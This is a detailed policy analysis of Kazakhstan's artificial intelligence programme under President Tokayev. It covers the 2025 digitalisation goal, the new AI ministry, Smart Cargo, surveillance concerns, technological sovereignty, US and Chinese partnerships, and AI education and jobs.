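# Kazakhstan's President Tokayev on artificial intelligence, risks and sovereignty

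## Tokayev's plan for a fully digital country

Kassym-Jomart Tokayev has been president of Kazakhstan since 2019. A career diplomat, he started in the Soviet foreign service, became independent Kazakhstan's foreign minister and later its prime minister, and headed the United Nations Office at Geneva from 2011 to 2013 before returning to chair the Senate. He governs about 20 million people in one of the world's largest countries by area, with an economy that still relies on oil, gas and metals. The president holds most of the power, and the orders he gives in his annual state-of-the-nation address bind the government. In his September 2025 address, Tokayev ordered the government to turn Kazakhstan into a "fully digital" country within three years, with artificial intelligence in every sector of the economy.

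### From a few lines in 2024 to a national goal in 2025

A year earlier, in his September 2024 address, *Just Kazakhstan*, Tokayev discussed AI only briefly, in the part on infrastructure. He called wide use of AI a priority but set no date for it. He told the government to build AI into "e-Government", the state's platform for online services, and to open a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Astana, the capital, in 2025. He also wanted a fibre-optic cable across the Caspian Sea by 2025, electronic tax procedures to reduce opportunities for corruption, and one medical information system to replace several dozen separate programs and databases.

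In his address of 8 September 2025, *Kazakhstan in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Tokayev set the three-year goal near the start and gave several major orders tied to it. He asked for faster adoption of the Digital Code, a framework law on digitalisation, data and platforms. He wanted a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, headed by a deputy prime minister. He told the government to bring AI into the whole economy and to combine its scattered projects into one strategy, "Digital Qazaqstan". He then went through the economy sector by sector, usually making a complaint and then giving an order.

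| Area | Tokayev's complaint | His order |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Bureaucracy is still a serious barrier for businesses | The State Revenue Committee, the tax and customs authority, must lead the state in digitalisation and use AI in taxpayers' interests |
| Water | Officials lack accurate data on supply; some canals lose 50–60% | One platform that uses AI to combine data on surface water and groundwater |
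| Land | Of 13.5 million hectares that the state took back, governors have passed on only 6 million | Electronic tenders, AI analysis of satellite images, a single digital land map |
| Freight | Carriers need a different digital system for each service, and sometimes paper too | Smart Cargo, a single customs and logistics system, by the end of October 2025 |
| Health care | Doubts about finances and about the monitoring of services | An AI system to monitor the quality and volume of medical services |
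| Legislation | 21 codes and over 300 laws, with amendments that contradict each other | A deep revision with the help of AI, and a new Regulatory Intelligence Centre |

AI can do much more for some of these orders than for others. Checking statutes for contradictions suits a language model well, since the whole input is text that already exists. AI can do little for the water platform at first. Tokayev said in the same speech that intake points have no modern measuring devices, so the platform would be combining data that nobody collects yet. Meters have to be installed first, and AI becomes useful only near the end of the project.

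### The case for hurrying

Tokayev argues, roughly, that AI is changing the world whatever Kazakhstan does, that delay would badly hurt the country, and that a ministry under a deputy prime minister can push through the changes Kazakhstan needs.

In the official English text on the website of Akorda, the presidential office, Tokayev tells parliament that there is no alternative to AI's growing influence because "this process is fundamentally changing the world order". In the foreign ministry's summary, the Government of Kazakhstan's *President Tokayev Outlines Vision for Kazakhstan's Digital Future* (2025), he declares that Kazakhstan has no alternative "but to embrace this transformation". The first claim is hard to dispute by now, but the second doesn't follow from it, because a government can accept that AI will reshape the world and still choose where to use it, in what order, and how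 much of it to build at home. A country can also use AI everywhere without being good at it, a worry that the English-language Astana Times raised in *Why Kazakhstan's AI Challenge Might Not Be Adoption, but Capability* (2026).

Tokayev warned parliament of "the most severe consequences" of delay, without naming them. His language has since grown stronger. In a January 2026 newspaper interview, reported in El.kz's *Kazakhstan must become a digital power, Tokayev* (2026), he called becoming a digital power "a matter of our collective survival as a civilized country". His concern is reasonable insofar as some states are pulling ahead with AI while others fall behind, and skills and good data take years to build up. But haste can also do harm, as Tokayev has acknowledged elsewhere. In 2024 he postponed the new Tax Code by a year, saying that rushing it was unacceptable. A government that buys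 software later also tends to get a cheaper and better tested product.

Tokayev comes close to contradicting his own case for an AI ministry. In the 2025 address he complained that three or four bodies share responsibility for attracting investment and that the problem remains unsolved. That seems like a reason to create a ministry, but he refused to, and instead put the prime minister in charge and gave him ten days to come up with proposals. He also complained that state organisations multiply without justification, and that the state has a share in nearly 25,000. The AI ministry doesn't add to the number of state bodies, since it replaces an old one, but any new drive then has to come from the minister's higher rank, which can't solve every problem. In the same speech Tokayev called it frustrating that some border and customs posts still have no reliable internet access. Someone has to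 pay for and install those lines, regardless of who is in the cabinet.

### The AI ministry and its powers

The ministry grew out of the Ministry of Digital Development, Innovation and Aerospace Industry. After the address, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov told that ministry to consider its own reorganisation, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *End-to-End Digitalization Along with Diversification Will Ensure Comprehensive Modernization of the Economy*. Its minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, stayed on with a higher rank. By mid-2026 he was reporting to the government as deputy prime minister and minister of artificial intelligence, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is Forming the Technological Foundation of the Digital Economy*.

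Madiyev's strongest source of influence is a shared platform called QazTech. Government bodies and state-linked companies have to move their systems onto it, as he reminded them at a meeting described in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Implementation of the President's Instructions*. That gives his ministry a say in how those organisations build software, but it doesn't put him in charge of the programme. Bektenov chairs the Digital Headquarters, which steers the strategy. He set it up in August 2025, before the address. A commission of several ministries handles operations, under the model in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Implementation of Presidential Instructions*.

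Tokayev approved Digital Qazaqstan by a decree of 9 June 2026, published in Russian as Казахстанская правда's *Указ Президента Республики Казахстан* (2026). He made the head of each state body personally answerable for the targets and told his own administration to check them. The decree also shows how an address becomes binding. Tokayev spoke in September 2025, in October signed a plan for carrying out the speech, and eight months later signed the strategy that the plan called for. He then gave the government three months to write an action plan, which Bektenov signed in August 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Government approves Action Plan to implement Digital Qazaqstan National Strategy through 2029*.

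By then, almost one of the three years had passed. The strategy, which runs to 2029, repeats the promise of a fully digital state "within the next three years". This in effect restarts the three-year period, moving the deadline from September 2028, three years after the speech, to mid-2029.

### What "fully digital" could mean

Tokayev did not define what counts as a fully digital country in the 2025 address. He has told the United Nations that about 90% of public services are already digital. If that is the measure, Kazakhstan was close to the goal when he set it, and three years is ample time for the remaining 10%. Yet he told parliament that for businesses "digitalisation is not fulfilling its intended purpose".

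Both statements can be true, because a service can count as digital once it has an online form, even if a haulier has to enter the same details in several systems and then carry a paper copy to the border. The share of services online is therefore a poor measure of whether life has got easier. Better measures, based on Tokayev's own complaints, would be the number of border posts with a working connection, the number of water intake points with a meter, the share of farmland that changes hands through electronic tenders, and the time a truck takes to cross the border. International Policy Digest, a foreign affairs magazine, picked out two pledges that Madiyev made in 2025, nationwide 5G by 2026 and mobile internet along every national and regional road by 2027. Such targets are useful because people can see when the government misses them.

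### One order followed through: Smart Cargo

Smart Cargo is a fair test because Tokayev set a deadline for it. He wanted the system running by the end of October 2025, less than eight weeks after the speech, with equal automated access for private companies.

The government says it met the date. On 9 December 2025 Transport Minister Nurlan Sauranbayev told the cabinet that the platform had gone live in October and had connected 30 government services, with 47 more public and private services to follow, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Trend. He also described real-time cargo tracking and AI assistants. A "green corridor" that would issue transit declarations automatically was still in preparation.

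Eight weeks is a short time to build a national customs system, so much of the work must have been connecting tools that ministries already had. Keden, the customs platform that replaces three older databases, was not ready. In November 2025, Kazakhstan's State Revenue Committee (2025) was only starting to test Keden's module for goods declarations, the basic customs clearance documents, and planned to launch it in mid-January. In the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Implementation of the Keden Platform and Modernization of Border Checkpoints*, Finance Minister Madi Takiyev later said that 16 of the 20 modules were working and credited the platform with a threefold cut in clearance time.

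In late April 2026, half a year after the launch, Sauranbayev was still forecasting that Smart Cargo would cut border crossings to 30 minutes, Usmanova (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan to cut border crossing time with Smart Cargo platform*. According to The Astana Times' *How Digital Systems, Smarter Borders Boost Eurasian Connectivity*, CarGoRuqsat, an electronic queue for trucks, and smart customs monitoring had together cut average processing to a reported 15 minutes for transit shipments and under an hour for imports. Perhaps the 30 minutes cover the whole crossing and the 15 minutes cover only the time at the counter. Without a common starting point, nobody can tell how much Smart Cargo has added.

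The order led to the on-time launch of a platform with real services. The order was meant to benefit hauliers, but that benefit came later and is much harder to establish.

### Delivery by the end of 2026

Tokayev declared 2026 the Year of Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, according to Kyrgyzstan-based Kabar's *Kazakh President declares 2026 as Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence*. Bektenov approved a plan for the year with eight priority areas and ten main initiatives, though the official opening was set for March, according to The Astana Times' *From Smart Cities to AI Education*. Legislation moved fastest, and by mid-year Madiyev could list the Digital Code, a Law on Artificial Intelligence, and further laws on digital assets, cybersecurity and data centres. In June officials put exports of IT services above $1 billion, Trend reported.

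A year after the address, Басенова (2026) concluded in *Как послание Президента отразилось на экономике Казахстана*, a review for the news site 365info, that Tokayev's orders had begun to turn into laws, projects and economic results. The laws exist, but the evidence for economic results is weaker than she suggests. Her main figure is growth of 6.5% in 2025, and Tokayev gave the speech in September of that year. Digital Qazaqstan could hardly have driven that growth, because it did not exist yet.

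Tokayev has been more critical. On 2 October 2026 he chaired the third meeting of the AI Council, a presidential body of Kazakh officials and foreign technology experts, which focused on industry. He told the government and Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund, to pick enterprises where AI could change the main production processes, and asked companies to search the whole production chain for where it would raise efficiency most. Omirgazy (2026), in *Tokayev Urges AI-Driven Industrial Transformation, Proposes 'Washington Model' for Global AI Governance*, also reported his explanation of why so little of this had happened. He said many promising projects pass the pilot stage and then get stuck in further approvals, repeated testing, complicated procurement and regulatory restrictions.

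That diagnosis is useful but awkward, because the state controls approvals and procurement, and a ministry under a deputy prime minister was supposed to clear such obstacles. Tokayev asked for a mechanism to speed up the move from pilot to commercial use. He also chose transport and logistics as the subject of the next meeting, which will bring the council back to Smart Cargo's field.

Four days later Bektenov reviewed the strategy with his ministers and set more deadlines, according to Номад's *В Правительстве рассмотрели исполнение поручений Президента по реализации мероприятий стратегии Digital Qazaqstan* (2026). The industry ministry got two months to name the enterprises that should adopt Kazakh digital products first. The energy ministry has until the end of 2028 to create digital twins (working computer models of a site) for the 12 main oil and gas fields. That is after September 2028,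 when the country was originally meant to be fully digital.

In his 2026 address, on 28 October, Tokayev reported that two supercomputers were in operation, a third was due by the end of the year, and the Caspian cable had been laid. But he said there were so far "more words than deeds" on digitalisation, and that real change sometimes gave way to automating existing procedures or holding various events. Ак Жайык, a weekly from Atyrau, took the headline of its report, *«Больше слов, чем дела»*, from that line. *Tokayev Calls for AI-Driven Digital Economy, Technology Push Across Industry* (Haidar, 2026) reported that he also criticised the purchase of expensive software by people with no clear idea of its use.

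This is to be expected when a president tells every ministry to adopt AI at once and holds its head personally responsible, because buying a system or holding a forum is the quickest way to have something to report. Tokayev's remedy was another government programme, this time for the practical use of digital technology across the economy, along with a simpler legal regime for digital work by the end of the year and pilot projects in 2027 to help rural producers sell online. He proposed a different theme for 2027, a Year of large-scale construction.

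Foreign interest has nevertheless grown. On 2 December, The Economist published an article titled "The world's least likely AI champion". Брынюк (2026), in *The Economist рассказал о курсе Токаева на развитие искусственного интеллекта*, summarised it for Astana TV as a look at Kazakhstan's bid to become an international AI centre.

### Surveillance and internet shutdowns

A state that links its databases can serve people faster and watch them more closely. Several of Tokayev's orders could have both effects. In his 2025 address, he praised biometric identification as a defence against online fraud and asked for a single digital system to track migration from abroad and within the country. Both measures have ordinary administrative purposes, but how far to trust them depends on the record of the authorities who will run them.

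That record is poor. In 2019 the authorities pressed internet users to install a state security certificate that would have let officials read encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked it in their browsers. Tokayev said that he had ordered a test, that it was over, and that people had no grounds for concern. In January 2022, when protests over fuel prices turned into deadly unrest, the authorities cut off the internet across the country for days, and card payments and cash machines failed too. Tokayev defended the restrictions at the time, arguing that free access to the internet did not mean freedom to publish slander and incitement.

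The shutdown matters for the three-year goal because each service that moves online would make another shutdown more harmful, to hospitals and hauliers as much as to protesters.

The government's present answer is the new Constitution, which voters approved in March 2026. Madiyev points out that it enshrines citizens' digital rights, including the protection of personal data. That is more than Kazakhs had in 2022. No court has yet had to decide whether the Constitution would stop an official from switching off the network in another emergency.

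## Technological sovereignty and foreign partners

Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to build, run and make decisions about the technology it depends on. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can develop or operate with its own people, data and computing, even if some parts are foreign. The Kazakh authorities can switch off the country's internet, but they can't make the chips its AI runs on or stop a foreign supplier from leaving.

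Neither term means self-sufficiency or state control of data. Even the United States is not self-sufficient, since a Taiwanese company makes the best American-designed chips on Dutch machines. And a government can keep every citizen's records on servers in its own capital but still depend on a foreign company for the software that reads them.

### What Tokayev means by sovereignty

On 3 December 2026 Tokayev told a meeting on People's Construction, a national building programme, that a flag and a coat of arms would soon not be enough to show that a state is sovereign. "The intellectual potential of states and their citizens has come to the forefront," he said, according to *Tokayev Links National Sovereignty to Intellectual Potential in AI Era* (Omirgazy, 2026). He added that people with "limited mental horizons" would not master powerful technologies, and that only smart, agile nations had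 a chance to lead the global process of AI sovereignty, by which he probably meant that they would be the first to have sovereign AI. A day earlier, Брынюк reported, he had said that Kazakhstan was no outsider in the high-tech race but was working hard not to be left behind.

In his September 2024 address, Tokayev treated AI as a matter of infrastructure and public services. But at the first meeting of the AI Council, in autumn 2025, he said, "It's about our sovereignty and the future of our generations", which Kupbayeva's *Tokayev on AI* used as its headline. Around the same time, according to Tengrinews' *Tokayev*, he gave scientists the historical parallel of China, which dominated the world economy in the 15th and 16th centuries but later lost that place. In his October 2026 address, which Номад reprinted, he admitted that 35 years after independence, Kazakhstan had not yet fully settled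 how to protect its sovereignty.

His fullest statement came at the AI Council's second meeting, on 4 May 2026. "Control over computing power, data, and communication channels determines the level of national independence," he said, according to Akorda's official text, *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the second meeting of the AI Development Council* (2026). He tied independence to equipment and data in May but to minds in December, although the December meeting was about construction. A country needs both, but it can't give both top priority in the same budget.

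### Three claims behind the argument

Tokayev's case depends on three claims: that countries without their own AI capacity fall behind, that this capacity comes first from people, and that a country can build it with foreign chips, capital and models.

Tokayev told the council in May that AI tends to concentrate capital and technology in the hands of global leaders, and that without timely action the resulting division would become permanent. He also agreed with experts who see Kazakhstan in a "middle-income trap", with growth from natural resources and cheap labour nearly used up. AI does concentrate capital and technology, but it is much less certain that the division would be permanent. His own favourite example is China, which he praised in Shanghai in July 2026 for becoming a first-rank power within 40 years. Countries that fall behind can evidently catch up, though it can take decades.

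Countries can also prosper with technology that others make. Most have never built an airliner and are no less sovereign for it. AI is a harder case because Tokayev wants to use it in tax collection, customs and the drafting of laws. A government that can't inspect or replace the system advising its tax inspectors gives up more control than an airline does by buying from Boeing.

Tokayev's emphasis on people holds up better. Engineers who can train models are the one part of the system that no foreign government can cut off by refusing a licence. However, they can leave, or work from home for somebody else. Higgsfield, the AI video company that Tokayev has said makes Kazakhstan proud, is based in San Francisco. Madiyev (2026) writes in *Kazakhstan's deputy PM*, an opinion piece for Newsweek, that much of its engineering talent is in Kazakhstan, its backers include the American chipmaker Nvidia,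 and the United States is its largest market. The company is a success for Kazakh engineers, but it gives the Kazakh state very little control.

Tokayev's whole argument could fail if his claim about foreign components is wrong, yet he rarely spells that claim out. He came closest in May, when he said that no country could fully realise the potential of AI alone. That is true, but it leaves open which components are safe to buy.

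### What Kazakhstan has

The national supercomputer, Alem.cloud, started work in July 2025 under the ministry that has since become the AI ministry. Its builders put its capacity at about two exaflops (two billion billion operations a second) at the low numerical precision that AI work allows. The machine is Kazakh-owned and located in Kazakhstan, but it uses H200 chips designed by the American company Nvidia, and Presight, an Abu Dhabi company, supplied it together with the ministry.

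Tokayev said that by October 2026 local companies and scientists were using two supercomputers, according to *Уже третий суперкомпьютер планируют запустить в Казахстане* (2026) in Russia's state newspaper, Российская газета. He promised very high performance from the third. In June officials had told him that a new supercomputer would start in October, according to Forbes.kz's *Токаеву доложили о запуске нового суперкомпьютера в Казахстане* (2026). If this is the same machine, it is a few months late, a minor delay for a project of this kind. The next step is computing on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin architecture, and the companies involved include Firebird, according to ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (2026), which summarised Nvidia's blog.

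Alem.ai, the international AI centre in Astana, is mostly a place to meet and learn. It has offices for start-ups and companies, and 1,300 children had begun lessons there around its launch, according to Astana Hub, the state-backed technology park. Students at the planned AI university were to get access to Alem.cloud and to a Kazakh-language model. That access may matter more for sovereignty than the building, because it helps a country develop people who can run such machines without help.

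Kazakhstan has two main language models of its own, one built on a foreign model and the other developed with a foreign company. The Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence at Nazarbayev University released KazLLM in December 2024, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The institute started with Llama, a downloadable model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on about 150 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish. Astana Hub and the Chinese company 01.AI developed the second model, AlemLLM, which followed in 2025 and has 247 billion parameters. In Astana Hub's own tests, AlemLLM outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o in Kazakh. That was a decent result at the time, but GPT-4o is now a very old model, and the result needs an outside check because Astana Hub was testing its own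 product.

Data may be the most neglected part. Tokayev complained in May that a vast amount of Kazakh information still existed only in paper archives, and ordered the government to turn it into datasets for training AI. Otherwise, he warned, investment in infrastructure would mostly "go into the sand". This is a sensible priority, because foreign companies have little commercial reason to scan Kazakh archives and no foreign government can withdraw the resulting datasets.

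Kazakhstan's planned data centres depend on electricity, and Russia has a role in the country's power supply even though Kazakhstan has its own fuel. Tokayev's main project is the "Data Center Valley", a large cluster for business and science. Early plans put it in the northern Pavlodar region, near some of the country's biggest coal-fired power stations. Kazakhstan gets most of its electricity from coal and has imported power from Russia to cover shortages. Russia's state company Rosatom is also leading the construction of Kazakhstan's first modern nuclear plant.

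| Layer | Who supplies it | What a withdrawal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, subject to US export rules | Existing machines keep running, but can't easily expand or get spare parts |
| Kazakh-language models | Kazakh developers, building on work by Meta and 01.AI | Little at first, because Kazakhstan has its own copies; the models then grow old |
| AI tools for teachers | OpenAI | Access could end at once |
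| Links abroad | Cable operators in several countries; SpaceX's Starlink satellites | Slower or dearer traffic, depending on which link fails |
| Electricity | Mostly Kazakh producers, with some imports from Russia | Shortages at peak hours |
| Skilled people | Kazakh schools and universities | No one can withdraw them, but they can emigrate |

The models Kazakhstan has already downloaded are less vulnerable to a foreign cutoff than they appear, because nobody can take the files back. Its supercomputers are more vulnerable, since chips age quickly and the replacements come from one company in one country.

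### The American partnership

Tokayev's visit to Washington in November 2025 produced 29 agreements worth about $17 billion, in areas from industry to health care, according to *Tokayev Prepares for G20 Summit in Miami Amid Deepening Kazakhstan-US Ties* (Omirgazy, 2026). One was a deal with Nvidia that officials valued at about $2 billion. Such figures usually reflect hopes more than actual orders, so the supercomputers now running are a better guide to what these partnerships have delivered.

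In June 2026 AI minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed Kazakhstan's accession to Pax Silica, a US-led group that wants trusted supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. He also signed a joint statement on research, investment and training. On 23 October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to Astana for the first time. He and Madiyev held a public conversation at Alem.ai, an event The Times of Central Asia had announced a month earlier. *NVIDIA CEO Proposes Kazakhstan as Global Hub for Physical AI* (Birbayeva, 2026) reports that Huang then met Tokayev and proposed making Kazakhstan a global hub for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and industrial equipment.

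Nvidia's Jensen Huang said AI needs energy first of all, along with people who know science, mathematics and technology, and that Kazakhstan has potential in each. He named Firebird's Kazakh company, the telecoms operator Kazakhtelecom and Higgsfield as Nvidia's partners, according to Время's *Токаев принял президента компании NVIDIA Дженсена Хуанга* (2026). Tokayev gave him the Order of Dostyk (Friendship), first class. Huang sells the chips that a physical AI hub would need, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence that Kazakhstan would make a good one, although its mines, oil fields and railways give it somewhere to test industrial AI.

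Nvidia also can't guarantee delivery, because in October 2023 the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to a group of countries that includes Kazakhstan. The main worry behind such rules is that a buyer might pass the chips, or computing time on them, to China or Russia, both of which border Kazakhstan. Membership of Pax Silica may make American officials friendlier, but it doesn't replace a licence. Madiyev wrote that cooperation "must respect applicable export controls".

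In November 2026, Tokayev declared support for Sberbank and Yandex in the Kazakh market, which made it harder for Kazakhstan to buy advanced American chips. Both are Russian companies with large AI businesses, and Sberbank has been under US blocking sanctions since 2022. The Ukrainian agency UNN reported his remarks under a headline that linked them to advanced American chips. Tokayev's support doesn't mean that either company will get restricted chips, but American licensing officers will want proof that they won't, and Kazakhstan will have to supply it with every new order.

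Madiyev's Newsweek piece gives the most candid account of what America gains. He argued that local developers will adapt American technology to Kazakh needs and so create "recurring demand for computing, software and specialized services". For Kazakhstan, that demand means dependence on American suppliers. The bargain may still be good for the country if its companies earn more from their applications than they pay for the computing, but Madiyev gives no figures that would show whether they will.

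### The Chinese partnership and the hub offer

Kazakhstan's AI cooperation with China involves fewer chips and more institutional ties. 01.AI worked on AlemLLM, and its chief executive, Kai-Fu Lee, spoke at the AI Council's meeting in May. Kazakhstan is also a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched.

Tokayev made his largest offer at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He presented Kazakhstan as a hub for technological connectivity, digital trade and international cooperation, citing its energy, critical minerals, transport corridors and growing digital infrastructure. He proposed a Kazakhstan-China Digital Bridge to speed up digital commerce. He also promoted Alatau City, a planned digital city with its own legal regime, as a place for foreign technology companies, "first of all, from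 China", according to Akorda's *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Omirgazy's *Tokayev Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance* (2026) notes that he wanted 2027 to be a year of joint AI projects.

In the same speech Tokayev said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. The hub doesn't by itself change Kazakhstan's position, because a country can rent land and sell electricity to foreign data centres while its own ministries still buy foreign software. Whether the hub builds Kazakh capacity depends on the contracts: how much computing they reserve for local users, who trains the staff, and who owns the equipment when the lease ends. Tokayev seems aware of the danger. In May he told the government to fit the Data Center Valley to the country's real needs, and said data centres were not "fashionable digital exhibitions".

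He also told the council that a hub must offer foreign companies inviolable institutions, a predictable jurisdiction and reliable digital infrastructure. The nationwide internet shutdown of 2022 counts against Kazakhstan on at least two of these, and companies will take it into account when choosing where to put their servers.

Kazakhstan's smaller hub plans also include Starlink gateway stations, which are meant to give neighbouring countries internet access, according to El.kz. Countries that rely on them would have a reason to want Kazakhstan to be stable, although SpaceX would still own the satellites.

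### Does working with both rivals spread the risk?

Kazakhstan has long followed what its diplomats call a multi-vector foreign policy, keeping working relations with Russia, China, the United States and Europe. An obvious objection to applying this policy to AI is that it replaces dependence on one power with dependence on two, the United States and China, which are competing with each other over the technology.

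Some evidence supports the objection. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter warning 35 partner countries that membership of Pax Silica may be incompatible with rival frameworks. The department had not sent the letter by early November, and the wording could still change. Astana made no public comment and continued with both partnerships. The energy news site OilPrice, to which Alekeyev links, ran a headline describing Kazakhstan as "caught in the crossfire" of an AI war.

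Alekeyev, writing in the opinion pages of The Astana Times, is more hopeful. He uses the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the capacity to set the framework in which other states must act. Washington and Beijing have this power in AI, while a country like Kazakhstan supplies territory, energy and raw materials. But smaller states can still choose among options set by others, and he thinks Kazakhstan uses this freedom to give each side a different role. It helps Washington promote its norms and gives Beijing an institutional presence.

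Working with both American and Chinese suppliers is clever diplomacy and has worked so far, but it protects Kazakhstan less than it seems to. Two suppliers protect a buyer only when one can replace the other, and a Chinese language model can't replace an American chip. The policy does spread the risk for models. If 01.AI withdrew, Kazakh developers could go back to Llama or pick another downloadable model, and if OpenAI ended its licences, teachers could switch to something else after a difficult month. Chips are much harder to replace. Kazakhstan could turn to Chinese ones, but that would mean rewriting software, accepting slower machines and probably annoying the US government enough to lose the American supply for good.

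Tokayev's claim that a country can build its capacity with foreign parts is about half right. Foreign parts helped Kazakhstan get working supercomputers and Kazakh-language models much sooner than it could have on its own, but it still cannot keep expanding without US approval. Even without making chips, the government could reduce that risk by holding spare parts, keeping engineers who can maintain the clusters themselves, and making sure essential services can run on the machines already in the country.

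Kazakhstan also has bargaining power because it is the world's largest uranium producer and has many of the minerals that Pax Silica is meant to secure. In Haidar's *Experts Say Tokayev's G20 Invitation Will Test Kazakhstan's Balancing Act* (2026), Kazakh business consultant Iskander Akylbayev argued that the country should use these resources to move up the value chain, rather than settle for selling raw minerals abroad and buying them back as finished technology. Haidar reported that Tokayev, in his October address, asked the government to consider a national stockpile of nonferrous and rare earth metals and to seek partnerships with developed countries. However, minerals are a slow form of leverage because a mine takes many years to open, while Washington can quickly refuse a chip licence.

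## Jobs, education and skilled trades

Tokayev told the United Nations General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that "AI and automation are expected to threaten jobs in many countries." He did not say whether Kazakhstan was one of them. According to the official text of the speech, *Statement by President of Kazakhstan Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at the General Debate* (2025), he proposed professional education as the remedy and wanted countries to "valorize the technical professions", that is, to give skilled trades and engineering a higher standing.

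Tokayev combines three claims here: AI will remove jobs, employers around the world increasingly want people with AI skills, and Kazakhstan is already short of skilled workers, a problem that has little to do with AI. He had made the second claim two weeks earlier in his 2025 address. In that address he also complained that foreigners were filling thousands of vacancies, many of them fairly well paid, while Kazakh engineers, builders and farm specialists left their fields for "quick earnings that require no special knowledge".

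All three can be true, but they call for different kinds of help. A building firm that can't find welders needs more people to train as welders. A clerk whose work AI now does needs a new occupation, and money to live on while learning it. Better trade schools help the firm, but they help the clerk only if the clerk is willing and able to become a welder.

### The shortage of skilled workers

At a government session in September 2026, officials put the worker shortage in construction and industry at 36,700, including 16,200 in construction and 14,400 in manufacturing, Время reported. Labour minister Askarbek Yertaev expects the economy to need 2.9 million more workers by 2035, 1.8 million of them in blue-collar jobs, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *By 2035, Kazakhstan's economy will require 2.9m specialists*. Many of the 2.9 million will replace people who retire or leave.

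Tokayev declared 2025 the Year of Working Professions to raise the prestige of trades and secure decent pay for them. Low prestige is part of the problem. Member of parliament Askhat Aimagambetov said that young Kazakhs competed hardest that year for university places in translation, international relations and law, fields he thinks AI may hit especially hard. But if well-paid jobs stay vacant, prestige can't be the only problem. Industry minister Yersaiyn Nagaspayev said that many workers lack the skills employers want, which a publicity campaign can't fix.

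More than 131,000 students are now learning a trade at 480 colleges, and this year's intake rose to 57,000. The campaign may have helped, but so did growth in the number of 15- to 18-year-olds, which officials expect to rise from 1.1 million to 1.5 million by 2030. The education ministry has also removed 66 programmes from its register because they didn't match the labour market. An intake of 57,000 a year would produce only about half a million tradespeople by 2035, well short of 1.8 million. The rest would have to come from short courses, training by employers, or abroad. Tokayev seems to accept this, because in the same address in which he complained about foreigners in Kazakh jobs, he asked for more foreign specialists, "above all, true masters in technical fields".

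### AI-Sana

Tokayev's main measure for university students is AI-Sana, a national training programme run by the science and higher education ministry. In the 2025 address he said it would involve up to 100,000 students in high-tech projects. *What is AI-Sana?*, a guide from the university EKTU, lists that number as the target for the second of four stages. The first stage offers introductory online courses to 650,000 students. The second teaches programming, machine learning and entrepreneurship, the third prepares 60,000 people to turn their ideas into businesses, and the last is supposed to produce 1,500 start-ups.

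By August 2025, more than 390,000 students had finished the introductory courses and AI had become a compulsory subject at all universities, El.kz reported. By mid-2026, nearly all students had taken a basic course and the number of certificates had passed 697,000, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *New Model of Science and Higher Education Development Being Implemented in Kazakhstan*. The target was 650,000 students, so some probably hold several certificates. The certificates also don't prove much skill. At one university in western Kazakhstan, 4,500 students had completed courses called "AI Overview" and "Search and AI", according to Atyrau University's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev’s 2025 Address to the Nation* (2025).

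Applicants for the second stage needed basic English and a completed introductory course. In March 2026 they took a 25-question test in which both score and speed counted, according to the ministry's call for applicants, *Start of Selection of 100,000 Participants for Stage II* (2026). Participants learn to code in Python, work on real problems from Kazakh industry and write a business plan. The ministry had planned to start in February, according to Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan to Launch OpenAI AI Projects and Reform Testing*. Zakon.kz's *100,000 Kazakhstani Students Are Studying AI Entrepreneurship* (2026) reports that teaching began on 15 April, with a curriculum by Paul Kim, a member of the AI Council.

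By July more than 87,000 students at 105 universities were taking part, close to the target. They had developed 442 "AI solutions", up from 229 early in the year, according to Astana TV's *AI-SANA* (2026). Of these, 188 are for education, the universities' own field. One, a Satbayev University system that supervises online exams, has more than 180,000 users, some of them abroad. The programme also showcases a chatbot that advises university applicants, but the National Testing Centre built it, so it is poor evidence of what students can do.

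Aimagambetov has a more basic objection. He told colleagues in April 2026 that Kazakhstan was "training an army of coders" just as AI had become able to write code, according to The Times of Central Asia's *AI in Kazakhstan to Affect Four Million Jobs in Next Decade* (2026). He said employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% in a year. That figure closely resembles one Stanford economists published in 2025 for American developers, so it may not describe Kazakhstan. His point about coders is still a good one, and science minister Sayasat Nurbek agreed. It weakens the case for the Python lessons more than for the rest of AI-Sana's second stage, because someone who knows what a mine or a hospital needs can get AI to write much of the code.

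### Schools and the new AI university

Tokayev wants AI education to start well before university. In the 2025 address he ordered a school programme and teaching materials on AI fundamentals, and training for teachers. He also asked for "Qazaq Digital Mektebi" (Kazakh Digital School), a model for small rural schools based on distance learning and AI. This is sensible, since a village with a few dozen pupils may have no physics teacher, and recorded lessons with an AI tutor are much better than no lessons. It depends on a good internet connection and an adult in the room who makes the children do the work.

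Training teachers may take longer than writing the lessons. Even at universities, only 54% of teaching staff had completed an AI course when Nurbek reported to the government, according to PrimeMinister.kz's *AI Can Increase the Productivity of 70% of Kazakhstan’s Workforce*.

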